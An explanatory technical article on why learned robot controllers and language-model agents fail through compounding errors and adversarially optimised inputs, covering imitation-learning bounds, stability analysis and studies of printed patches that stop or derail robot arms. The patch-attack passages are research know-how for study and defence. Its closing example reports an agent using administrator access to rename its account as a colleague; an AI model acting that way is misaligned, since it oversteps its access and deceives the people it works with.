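# Making Learned Robots and AI Systems Robust to Compounding Errors and Adversarial Inputs

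## What learned controllers are, and two ways small errors defeat them

A learned controller is a program that chooses a machine's movements using a rule it learned from data, whereas older controllers follow equations that an engineer wrote. Learned controllers now run robot arms that fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and plug in cables. They can be skilful but fragile, and researchers have long known two forms of this fragility. In one, which a road-following project described in 1988, the controller's own small errors carry the machine step by step into situations that its training never covered. In the other, which machine-learning researchers reported in 2013, someone makes a carefully chosen change to what the camera records, often one too slight for a person to care about, and the program's output immediately goes wrong.

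### Observing and acting in a loop

Roboticists call the learned rule a *policy*. It is a function that takes an observation, such as a camera image together with the angles of the arm's joints, and outputs the next action. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence write it as π(a | o), the probability of taking action a after observation o. The arm carries out the action, which changes the scene, and the policy then receives a new observation. A *rollout* is one run of this loop from start to finish, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in the task.

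A robot arm can take thousands of steps to put a plug in a socket. In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues had an arm insert a charger into a power strip, one of four tasks that each lasted between 30 and 120 seconds. At 50 commands a second, that is 1,500 to 6,000 steps, and each step starts wherever the last one left the plug. The delicate final phase alone typically took between 250 and 1,000 steps. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses a shorter version of the task, in which each attempt begins with the plug already in the gripper and ends after at most 190 steps.

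A policy acts in *closed loop* if it takes a fresh observation at each step. It acts in *open loop* if it computes a series of actions from one observation and carries them out without taking another. An arm in open loop would photograph the socket once and then push the plug in. If the plug slipped in the gripper on the way, the remaining actions would not correct for it.

### Copying an expert, and practising

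The simplest way to train a policy is *behaviour cloning*. A person repeatedly steers the arm through the plug task by remote control while a computer records each observation and the person's action. A training algorithm then adjusts a neural network until its output for each recorded observation comes close to the recorded action. Xu and colleagues collected between one and ten hours of these demonstrations for each task. Amin and colleagues point out that a cloned policy can at best perform as well as its demonstrations. People also find it hard to demonstrate very precise work consistently.

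With *reinforcement learning*, the arm also learns from practice. It makes an attempt, a *reward* scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. The reward can be as simple as a person marking each attempt as a success or a failure, as in experiments by Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues started from a cloned policy and had the arm practise the hardest few seconds of each task over 400 to 1,000 attempts.

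When plugging in a network cable, the cloned policy would bring the connector up to the port, back off, readjust and try again, sometimes several times. After practice, the arm inserted the connector in one fluid motion. If the first push missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector slightly, a technique that does not appear in the demonstrations.

### What goes in and what comes out

The cloned policy in those experiments, π0.6, was a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. It takes in up to four camera images, an instruction such as "plug in the charger", and readings of the robot's position. One part of the network, which began as a general model of images and text, encodes these inputs, and a second part produces the movements.

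What comes out is a series of 50 actions, enough for one second. Roboticists call such a series an *action chunk*. The arm carries out only the beginning of it, for example the first 20 actions, and then takes new images and computes a new chunk. It therefore runs in open loop for four tenths of a second at a time, inside a larger closed loop. (Physical Intelligence has since brought out newer models, among them π0.7 in April 2026.)

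A language model acting as an *agent* runs the same loop in text. Its observation is the user's request plus everything that has happened since, including its own earlier commands and their results. Its action is the next command, such as an edit to a file. The result becomes part of the next observation, so an early bad edit can affect everything the model does later. One system can be both kinds of controller. Le Fil Robotique's *MotorMind* (2026), an article on a French robotics news site, describes a system in which a general vision-language model proposes an arm movement without any training on the task. Ordinary control software executes the movement and reports the result back.

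### A 2 mm error that grows

Suppose the people who demonstrated the plug task always brought the plug to within a millimetre of the socket's centre line. The cloned policy copies them closely but not exactly, and at one step it leaves the plug 2 mm too far to the left. A person would easily correct this. But the wrist camera now records the socket from a position that appears nowhere in the demonstrations, so training never determined what the network should output for such an image. The network still outputs an action, and it may well be a poor one, such as moving the plug another 2 mm to the left. The next image is even further from the demonstrations, the next action is worse, and after a dozen steps the prongs are grinding against the plastic beside the holes.

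*Covariate shift* is the difference between the situations a policy trained on and those its own actions lead it into. It leads to *compounding error*, in which each mistake makes later mistakes larger or more likely. A test on held-out demonstrations will not expose compounding error, because every image in them comes from the expert's path. The policy can match the expert almost perfectly on those images and still fail once its own actions determine what the camera records.

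Errors compound on real robot arms. In *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026), an arm controlled by a VLA trained on 48 demonstrations had to pick up a connector and insert it into a port with 1 mm of clearance. Variation in the pickup led to grasps and arm positions outside the training data, which affected the insertion. Xu and colleagues tested their two hardest tasks both from the beginning and from a reset position just before the delicate phase. Success was lower on the full task, which they attributed to errors compounding from the earlier grasping and lifting.

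Errors do not always grow, though. The cloned policy was already fairly reliable on the charger task. A bevelled socket can guide a misaligned prong in, and demonstrations that include recoveries teach the policy to recover from errors. An engineer can often work out in advance whether a given error will grow or shrink.

The first report of the problem was a warning in Dean Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN*, which described a small neural network that steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. He had trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads seen from many positions and angles. For each picture, the correct output was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead, so the training data already included examples of recovery. Pomerleau wanted to train later versions on real images while a person drove,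 but he warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of returning to the centre after a mistake. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he reported that a later version learned from a human driver in under five minutes.

### A sticker that works at once

A patterned sticker on the table near the socket can make the policy fail even when the plug is exactly where the demonstrators had it. The socket is still in plain view and the correct action is the same, but if someone computed the pattern to mislead the policy, the policy's first action can send the arm somewhere else entirely.

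Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, produced this effect on a real robot arm whose task was to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they brought a printed patch into the camera's view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. They did not change the policy or the instruction.

The sticker makes the camera image an *adversarial input*, one that someone has deliberately changed to make a learned system get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes as small but "intentionally worst-case". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits them with the discovery. They searched for the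 smallest change to an image that would make an image classifier give the wrong answer. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

Any network will fail if an attacker can change the image without limit, so a claim of robustness must specify how much change is allowed. This limit is called the *perturbation budget*. For small photographs, a common budget is 8/255 per pixel, which means no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential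 misalignment*, give the example of a network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% robust accuracy.

A sticker needs a different kind of limit. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) limits the patch's visible area but allows any pattern within it. The change counts as small because it covers only part of the scene and is irrelevant to the task.

### One amplifier in time, another in depth

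In both failures, a small deviation gets amplified. The drifting plug's error grows because the loop feeds each error into the next observation. The sticker's effect can grow in a single pass through the network, because each layer works on the previous layer's output and can enlarge any difference in it. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on this enlargement for each of eight layers in one image classifier, and found factors between 2.75 and 11. These bounds allow for large amplification but don't prove that it happens.

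The deviations themselves have little in common. The policy produces the 2 mm error itself, and a similar error will appear somewhere in a hundred runs of the arm. The sticker's pattern comes from outside and is close to the worst its maker could find. Random patterns would rarely match it, so a hundred ordinary rollouts can measure the drift fairly well without revealing that such a sticker would work.

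A new observation also helps far more with compounding errors than with adversarial inputs. A new image of the misplaced plug contains the information the policy needs to correct it, but an adversarial patch on the table will still be there in the next image. Han and colleagues' arm stayed still for as long as the patch was in view.

Ordinary noise, such as grain in the image or play in the joints, is a third thing. It pushes at random, now left and now right, so that much of it cancels out unless the loop amplifies it. It can start a drift, but nobody has aimed it. Plain lack of skill is different again: an arm that never learned to insert a plug will fail from a perfect starting position with no sticker in sight. Starting the arm from well-demonstrated positions is therefore a useful check. If it succeeds from there and fails after a full approach, compounding error is the likely cause.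 (Failure from there is harder to read, since even the last phase has hundreds of steps in which to drift.)

The matching control for the sticker is a pattern of the same size that wasn't designed to cause failures. In Han and colleagues' simulations, one VLA failed in 23.5% of rollouts with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary-looking patch and 100% with the optimised patch. Some of the added failures therefore come from having an unfamiliar object in view, and the rest come from the choice of pattern.

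In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on five policies, two VLAs and three "world action models", which also use predictions of how the scene will change. They computed their patches against one policy, FastWAM, and used them unaltered on the other four. The table gives average success in simulation over 400 rollouts per policy and condition. The last column covers two versions of the optimised patch.

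| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5–35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8–41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8–41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3–50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3–26.0% |

These patches were large, 25 cm square, and lay directly beneath the object the arm had to handle, so we can infer little from them about a small sticker off to one side. But they do show that ordinary performance is a poor guide to how well a policy withstands an optimised patch. LaWAM was the most successful policy both with no patch and with a random one, yet the optimised pattern still reduced its successes by more than half. A policy can limit its own errors over hundreds of steps and tolerate random clutter, but have almost no protection against a deliberately chosen pattern.

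Protection against stickers would not stop drift either. A defence against adversarial inputs is meant to keep the output the same when the image changes slightly. But a plug that sits 2 mm off also changes the image only slightly, and the output then has to change so that the arm moves back. A policy that ignored every small difference would ignore the sticker, but it would also leave the plug misaligned.

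The two failures can also combine. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has access only to the start of a rollout and must choose one fixed patch for the rest. Their patches compounded failures in perception and control, and significantly reduced success in simulation and on real robots. For the arm with the plug, a sticker that causes an error of only 2 mm at the wrong moment could be enough to make the task fail, if the loop then amplifies that error.

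## Working out whether small errors will grow

Whether a 2 mm error fades, persists or ruins the insertion depends mainly on what one trip round the loop does to it. A one-line model is enough to see this. Let x(t) be the plug's sideways distance from the socket's centre line at step t, in millimetres, and suppose the policy adds a fresh error e at every step:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + e

Each step multiplies the existing deviation by the factor a. If the plug starts on the centre line, its deviation after T steps is e(1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)), which equals e(a^T − 1)/(a − 1), or Te when a = 1. The table gives the results for e = 0.01 mm.

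| Factor a | Deviation after 50 steps | All 50 deviations added up | Steps to reach 1 mm | Typical deviation after 50 steps if e is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 mm | 4.1 mm | never | 0.02 mm |
| 1 | 0.50 mm | 12.8 mm | 100 | 0.07 mm |
| 1.1 | 11.6 mm | 123 mm | 26 | 2.6 mm |

The last column is for ordinary noise of the same typical size. Even then, the plug ends up millimetres away at a = 1.1.

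A more accurate policy helps little when a is above 1. Halving e to 0.005 mm means the plug is 1 mm off at step 32 instead of step 26. Lowering a from 1.1 to 0.9 keeps the deviation below 0.1 mm at every step.

The factor is a property of the arm and the policy together. An arm that simply stays where it is has a = 1. If the policy removes a tenth of the misalignment at each step, a is 0.9, and if it adds a tenth, a is 1.1. The policy that responded to a 2 mm error by moving another 2 mm the same way had a = 2. Correcting too hard is also dangerous: a policy that moves the plug back by 2.1 times its deviation has a = −1.1, so the plug swings from side to side, further each time. What matters is whether the size of a, ignoring its sign, is above or below 1. (A real arm has many joints, which turns a into a matrix, and its value changes from one position to another.)

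### Why one mistake can cost the rest of the task

In many tasks, such as choosing a button in a video game, an action is either right or wrong, so there is no distance to track. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much worse a cloned policy can perform than its expert in such tasks. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. The task lasts T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible.

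Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations where ε applies. The probability that it makes a mistake within the T steps is therefore at most Tε. After that mistake, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covered. It has no guarantee from training there, so it could incur the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the probability by this total gives an extra cost of at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 10, out of a possible 100.

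On some tasks, errors do as much damage as the bound allows. *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially*, an explanatory article, describes one such task. The right first action leads to a safe state where the expert stays at no cost, and the wrong one leads to a state that costs 1 at every step. Suppose a policy gets the first action wrong in 10% of rollouts and would otherwise copy the expert perfectly. Averaged over 100 steps, its error rate is only 0.001, but one rollout in ten costs 100, so the average cost is 10. An arm that sometimes drops the plug behind the table at the start has much the same problem. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the worst case is about half as bad, because after a late mistake there are fewer steps left to add cost.

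Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a similar result for predicting sequences. It covers the case where one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip happens to set the sequence right. At the same ε, the formula gives about 4.7 wrong outputs in 100, compared with 0.1 if slips did not affect later outputs.

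The cost is much lower when mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and they prove that the extra cost is at most uTε. The proof starts with the policy controlling only the first step and the expert doing the rest, then gives the policy the first two steps, and so on up to T. Each extension adds one opportunity for a mistake, which the expert then repairs, so it raises the expected cost by at most u times the probability of that mistake.

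With u = 1, the example's extra cost falls from 10 to 0.1. If the expert needs five costly steps to get the plug back in line, the extra cost is 0.5. If the plug is out of reach behind the table, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. Recovery in one step is demanding for a physical task, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes it as often a very strong requirement.

The two bounds are not directly comparable because ε means something different in each. In uTε, it is the error rate in the situations that the policy's own actions lead to, which behaviour cloning neither measures nor reduces. To get the better bound, a builder needs the expert's advice in those situations, for example by using the training method DAgger.

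The summed deviations in the first table follow the same pattern. At a = 0.9, the deviation levels off, so the sum eventually grows in proportion to T. The sum grows with T² at a = 1 and exponentially at a = 1.1.

### When the length of the task drops out

The T²ε bound assumes that the error rate stays fixed as the task gets longer. But a builder usually has a fixed number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more examples to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the dependence on task length can then disappear.

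Their result concerns policies trained with *log loss*, which is −ln p when the policy gave the expert's recorded action a probability p. A recorded action that the policy gave a 90% chance adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave a 1% chance adds about 4.6. Language models are trained with the same loss.

Suppose the training algorithm picks from N candidate policies using n demonstrations, and R is the largest total reward that a rollout can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's average reward is within 8R·ln(2N/δ)/n of the expert's. This bound does not depend on the task's length, T. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, a reward of 1 for success and δ = 0.05, the policy's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

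The result depends on several conditions:

- The candidates include the expert's own policy, a condition called *realisability*.
- R does not grow with the length of the task. A single reward for success satisfies this. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T.
- The policy uses the same network weights at every step. A separately learned function for each step would bring in another factor of T.
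- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, the horizon can still drop out, but the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of n.

The proof is based on whole rollouts. The policy and the expert produce the same rollout until they first disagree, so the probability of any disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. A rollout loses nothing if they never disagree and at most R if they do. Summing the log loss over a demonstration scores the policy on the whole demonstration, so training reduces the probability of any disagreement, at a rate that depends on n but not on T.

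This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound. The probability of any disagreement is at most Tε, and if R = T, multiplying Tε by R gives T²ε again. Foster and colleagues add that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, the probability of a disagreement need not rise as the task gets longer.

They tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and on an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 300. The shortfall did not grow with the horizon in either. They also proved that, under their conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better for every set of candidate policies, even if all mistakes are recoverable. They still expect such methods to help in practice, where the conditions may not hold.

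Realisability is the condition most likely to fail on a robot. A person demonstrating the plug task may respond to something the cameras do not record, in which case no policy working from those images can match the person exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which the expert had information that the policy lacked. The cloned policy's shortfall depended strongly on horizon, and DAgger's less so. The paper suggests that the main cause may be a mismatch between the expert and the available policies rather than a shortage of data. Better training can only partly make up for such a mismatch. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that error amplification is avoidable in principle, but that there is a limit to what any efficient algorithm can achieve.

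### Incremental stability

Counting mistakes works poorly for a robot arm. If the expert moved the plug 1.37 mm, a policy that moves it 1.36 or 1.38 mm has, strictly speaking, made a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a curve that an algorithm must learn from n exact points. The algorithm can get within about 1/n of the curve elsewhere, but the probability of hitting it exactly is zero. The mistake probability ε is therefore 1, which gives a bound of T², and that is no use when the cost cannot exceed T.

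For continuous actions we need to know how far apart two trajectories get. Take two copies of the same arm, starting in states x(1) and x′(1) and receiving commands u(k) and u′(k) at each step k. The arm is *incrementally stable* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every choice of starts and commands,

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ C·ρ^(t−k)·‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

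where the double bars mean distance and the sum runs over k = 1 to t. The first term is what remains of the difference in starting positions. The sum is what remains of each difference in commands, and older differences count for less because ρ is below 1. In the one-line model with a = 0.9, we can take C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. Commands that always differ by 0.01 mm then keep the copies within 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 mm of each other, as in the table.

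*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes incremental stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. An arm is *open-loop stable* if the inequality holds for the arm alone. It is *closed-loop stable* with a given policy if the inequality holds while that policy is running, where u is now an extra push added to the policy's actions. Many arms are open-loop stable when the policy's commands are target positions, because a fast conventional controller beneath the policy pulls the arm towards each target.

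Small errors have a limited effect if the loop with the copied policy is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the extra cost is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the policy's total error on the expert's own path, where L limits how sharply the policy's action can change with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the multiplier is 30, however long the task. However, the builder usually knows only that the expert's loop is stable.

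### How copying can destabilise a stable system

An arm can be unstable under the control of a close copy of an expert, even if it is stable by itself and under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a pair of systems that demonstrates this. The numbers below are one instance of their construction.

Let s be the plug's sideways offset and w its tilt, and let the policy control two pushes, p on the offset and q on the tilt. The two systems are:

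| System | Next offset | Next tilt | Expert's pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 1.4s + 0.6w + p | −0.6s + 0.2w + q | p = −1.4s − 0.6w, q = 0.6s |
| Alternating | −0.9s + 0.6w + p | 0.2w + q | p = 0.9s − 0.6w, q = 0 |

Both systems are stable without pushes. In the braked system, an offset would grow by 40% per step by itself, but it also produces an opposite tilt, which then pulls the offset back. In the alternating system, the offset switches sides and shrinks by a tenth at each step. Both systems are also stable under their experts, who bring the offset to zero in one step.

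Suppose that every demonstration starts with some tilt but no offset. Both experts then push with p = −0.6w and q = 0, the offset stays at zero, and the tilt shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. The two sets of demonstrations are therefore identical. They contain no example of how to respond to an offset, which is where the experts differ.

A policy trained on these demonstrations will learn to push with p = −0.6w + k·s, where the demonstrations leave k undetermined. Copying the −0.6w causes the problem because it cancels the effect of tilt on offset, which limited the offset's growth in the braked system. Each step now multiplies the offset by 1.4 + k in the braked system and by −0.9 + k in the alternating system. The braked system is stable only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and the alternating system only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of k stabilizes both.

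The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes an offset grow by 15% per step in either system, so an initial offset of 0.001 mm exceeds 1 mm after 50 steps. A policy that never pushed would be stable in both systems, but it would not copy the expert.

In this example, a policy could learn the demonstrated part perfectly and never produce an offset, so for the full proof Simchowitz and colleagues added a second region where the expert's action is a complicated curve. Any policy trained on a finite number of demonstrations gets this curve slightly wrong, and the loop amplifies the resulting small offset.

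### The stable and unstable cases

Their theorem for stable systems applies to policies that are smooth, memoryless and simply random. *Smooth* means that the average action changes gradually with the state, without jumps or sharp bends. *Memoryless* means that the action depends only on the current state. *Simply random* means that any randomness has the same distribution in every state, which includes policies with no randomness. An ordinary neural network that outputs one action for each state and is trained to minimise squared error typically meets all three conditions.

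For any method that learns such policies from demonstrations alone, at least one system in the family has an error in use of at least a constant times 1.05^T times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 for 50 steps, 130 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. This holds even though the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. A better training algorithm doesn't help if it produces the same kind of policy, and neither does offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data without further practice. Knowing the system's equations would help, because the builder could then rule out policies that destabilise it.

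This particular construction no longer works if any one of the three restrictions is dropped. In a one-dimensional version, the policy must cancel a push of known strength but unknown direction. A policy with memory can observe which way the system moved and correct for it. A policy that alternates between the two possible corrections also works, since one of them brings the deviation to zero, where it stays. A policy that picks between them at random works too, though it can make the deviation much larger before it picks the right one.

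Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on their stable system. As training went on, ordinary behaviour cloning improved on held-out demonstrations but got worse in rollouts. Because the system was stable if left alone, pushing it at random gave smaller long-run errors than any learned policy that took a fresh observation at every step. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary cloning, and executing action chunks improved them further.

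The result is much harsher if the system is stable under the expert's control but may not be stable by itself. In the worst case, any policy learned from expert demonstrations alone has an error of at least a constant times 2^T times the achievable training error, again up to a ceiling. At that rate, an error of 0.001 reaches 1 in ten steps. This holds even for policies that use memory, jumps or elaborate randomness. The proof requires a system with many dimensions, at least 37 for a 50-step task, so it does not apply to the one-line model.

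Different data does help in both cases. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the expert's demonstrations spread out sufficiently in all directions around the usual path, ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth, even in a system that is unstable by itself. Injecting noise while the expert demonstrates is one way to spread them out.

Many VLAs divide each action's range into bins and predict a bin rather than a continuous value, much as a language model predicts a word. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, worked out when this keeps errors under control. If the system is stable under the expert and nearby states give nearly the same probabilities over bins, rounding actions to bins adds a performance loss of order T² times the average rounding error, where T is the number of steps. That is far better than exponential growth,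 but the multiplier is still large, at 10,000 for 100 steps.

The choice of bins also matters. Some VLAs replace evenly spaced bins with a learned codebook, a set of representative actions chosen to fit the demonstrations. Cao and Xie constructed a stable system in which a codebook has a tiny average error on the expert's data, but the policy loses a fixed share of the reward at every step. Almost identical states can get very different codes, so a small drift is enough to trigger the wrong action.

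### How the results fit together

The results differ mainly in their assumptions. In the table, "at most" marks a guarantee, and "at least" marks a worst case that some system in the family will produce. The last column leaves out constants and ceilings.

| Result | Actions | Main assumptions | Extra cost over T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | right or wrong | error rate ε on the expert's path | at most T²ε |
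| Ross and colleagues | right or wrong | error rate ε on the policy's own path; one mistake costs at most u | at most uTε |
| Foster and colleagues | policy can match the expert's exactly | log loss; expert among N candidates; shared weights; consistent expert; total reward at most R | at most R·ln(N)/n |
| Cao and Xie | continuous, put into bins | log loss; stable system; smooth probabilities | at most T² × rounding error, plus T × learning error |
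| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable case | continuous | system and expert's loop stable; policy smooth, memoryless and simply random | at least 1.05^T × training error |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable case | continuous | only the expert's loop stable; any policy | at least 2^T × training error |

Robot builders usually benefit most from finding out whether a policy learned from demonstrations corrects small deviations that the demonstrations never contained. If it does, the length of the task matters much less.

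### What to expect from an actual arm

The exponential results are *lower bounds*. They show that every method of a certain kind will fail on at least one system in a family, but not that such systems are common. A policy with k = −1.4 fails badly on the alternating system but does perfectly on the braked one, and a real arm is only one system. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also had continuous actions, yet its cloned policy did no worse over 500 steps than over 50.

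In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured error growth directly in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At thousands of points along recorded movements, he added a small random error to a single action, usually about as large as the policy's typical error. He then replayed the remaining actions unchanged and recorded how far the disturbed movement moved away from the original. The slope of the logarithm of this distance gives a growth rate λ per step, which corresponds to a = e^λ in the one-line model.

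Over 24 steps, the median λ was between 0.006 and 0.026, depending on the task and the source of the movements. This means a was between about 1.006 and 1.026, so a typical error grew by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9. The median was highest for hanging up a tool, which requires a precise insertion. At most of the points, the error neither clearly doubled nor clearly halved. The error clearly shrank at no more than about 5% of points in any task.

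Goyal found that errors grew mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off, so these rates shouldn't be extended over a whole task. At λ = 0.026, an error would grow about 200-billion-fold in 1,000 steps, which is absurd for an arm on a table. The share of points that counted as unstable also depended on the number of steps. In a simple lifting task, it was 70% when he measured over 8 steps but only 21% over 24. A growth rate therefore means little without the number of steps it was measured over.

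Goyal also repeated the test with the policy taking a new observation after every step. This often stopped the clear growth, but it rarely made the error clearly shrink. The policies had learned from demonstrations without special training in recovery. Each test added only one error, whereas a policy in real use makes a new one at every step. If old errors persist without growing much, new ones can still add up, as they do at a = 1.

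More demonstrations can reduce the problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding error significantly influenced how often a policy should take a new observation, but only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. Adding more demonstrations beyond 200 made only a modest difference.

A builder can run Goyal's test on a simulated copy of the robot, or a rougher version on the robot itself by nudging the arm and recording whether it returns. The result may differ between free space and contact with the socket, so both are worth testing, and the test is worth repeating after any change to the controller underneath the policy. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, calculated that the stiffness and damping of that controller affect how far a cloned policy's errors grow. The guarantee was weakest for a stiff, lightly damped controller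 and strongest for a soft, heavily damped one. Two robots whose policies have the same error on held-out demonstrations can therefore fail at different rates.

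## Whether errors compound in language models

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that makes a mistake has to continue from it. Much of a model's training is a form of behaviour cloning, since it learns to predict what human writers wrote next. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that this prevents language models from producing reliable long answers. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, he used a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (*autoregressive* means that each output feeds into the next).

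Imagine all possible answers to a question as a tree that branches at every token. Some branches can still lead to a correct answer and the rest cannot. Suppose each token has a probability e of leaving the good branches, and there is no way back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e = 1%, this is 90% after 10 tokens, falls below one half at 69 and is about 0.004% after 1,000.

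Covariate shift makes it plausible that a language model can't recover from an error. People seldom make the same mistakes as a model, so the training text has few examples of how to continue after them.

### Independence and no recovery

The formula multiplies the same factor n times, so it assumes that every token carries the same risk of error regardless of the task or what came before, but real risks vary. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk per token. The average risk is still 1% at the start, but the overall success rate is 62% after 69 tokens and never falls below 50%.

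The quickest replies challenged the other assumption, that a model cannot recover from an error. A model that reasons in writing can make a wrong estimate, notice the error and correct it. As the answer gets longer, it can therefore become more likely to be right, which the formula rules out.

Defenders of the argument answered that the drift away from human text remains. If a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writing, a long text it generates will be exponentially less probable as human writing than a person's text of the same length. But an improbable text can still be correct, and a model only needs to continue sensibly from the text so far, not reproduce a particular essay. The training text also contains many small slips followed by correct writing, which may be why models stay grammatical over long outputs. If so, models should have the most trouble with writing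 such as scientific papers, where people don't publish their corrections.

Miranda (2026), in the Stanford blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra in LeCun's formula but asks whether its assumptions hold for models that work with a *verifier*, a program that checks each step. For example, the proof checker Lean can reject an invalid step, and the model can then go back and try another. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state model, in which an answer goes off track with probability e at each step and, once off track, returns with probability r. As the answer gets longer, the probability of being on track falls toward zero under LeCun's formula but settles at r/(e + r) in the two-state model, or about 96% with e = 1% and r = 25%. The post reports no measurements.

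A defender of the argument could keep the "no way back" assumption by counting only fatal errors, those the model cannot recover from. The probability of success is then the product of (1 − e) over all the steps, with a separate fatal error rate e for each step. This formula holds for any system, so it predicts nothing until someone measures the fatal error rate and whether it changes from step to step.

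### What recovery does to the sum

Suppose one step in a hundred contains an error, but the model or a verifier catches nine errors in ten before they do harm. Then 0.1% of steps contain a harmful error, and the probability of success falls below one half at 693 steps instead of 69. It still declines exponentially, but ten times more slowly.

Errors often cause harm some time after they occur. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this with three states. A run is *clean* if nothing is wrong, *contaminated* if an error has entered the agent's plan, notes or files but the task could still succeed, and *failed* if the damage is permanent. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

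The table uses the paper's illustrative values, q = 3% and b = 5%, which are not fitted to any real agent. The paper compares r = 0 with r = 25%, and the other two rows follow from the same model.

| Chance of recovery at each contaminated step (r) | Share of errors eventually repaired | Runs not yet failed after 100 steps | Step at which survival falls below one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11% | 44 |
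| 5% | 50% | 31% | 63 |
| 25% | 83% | 64% | 154 |
| 45% | 90% | 76% | 246 |

If an agent repairs errors at rate r and errors become permanent at rate b, the share repaired is r/(r + b). The agent can raise this share by finding errors sooner or by delaying actions it cannot undo.

In one of their examples of contamination, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the office chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, during which nothing new went wrong.

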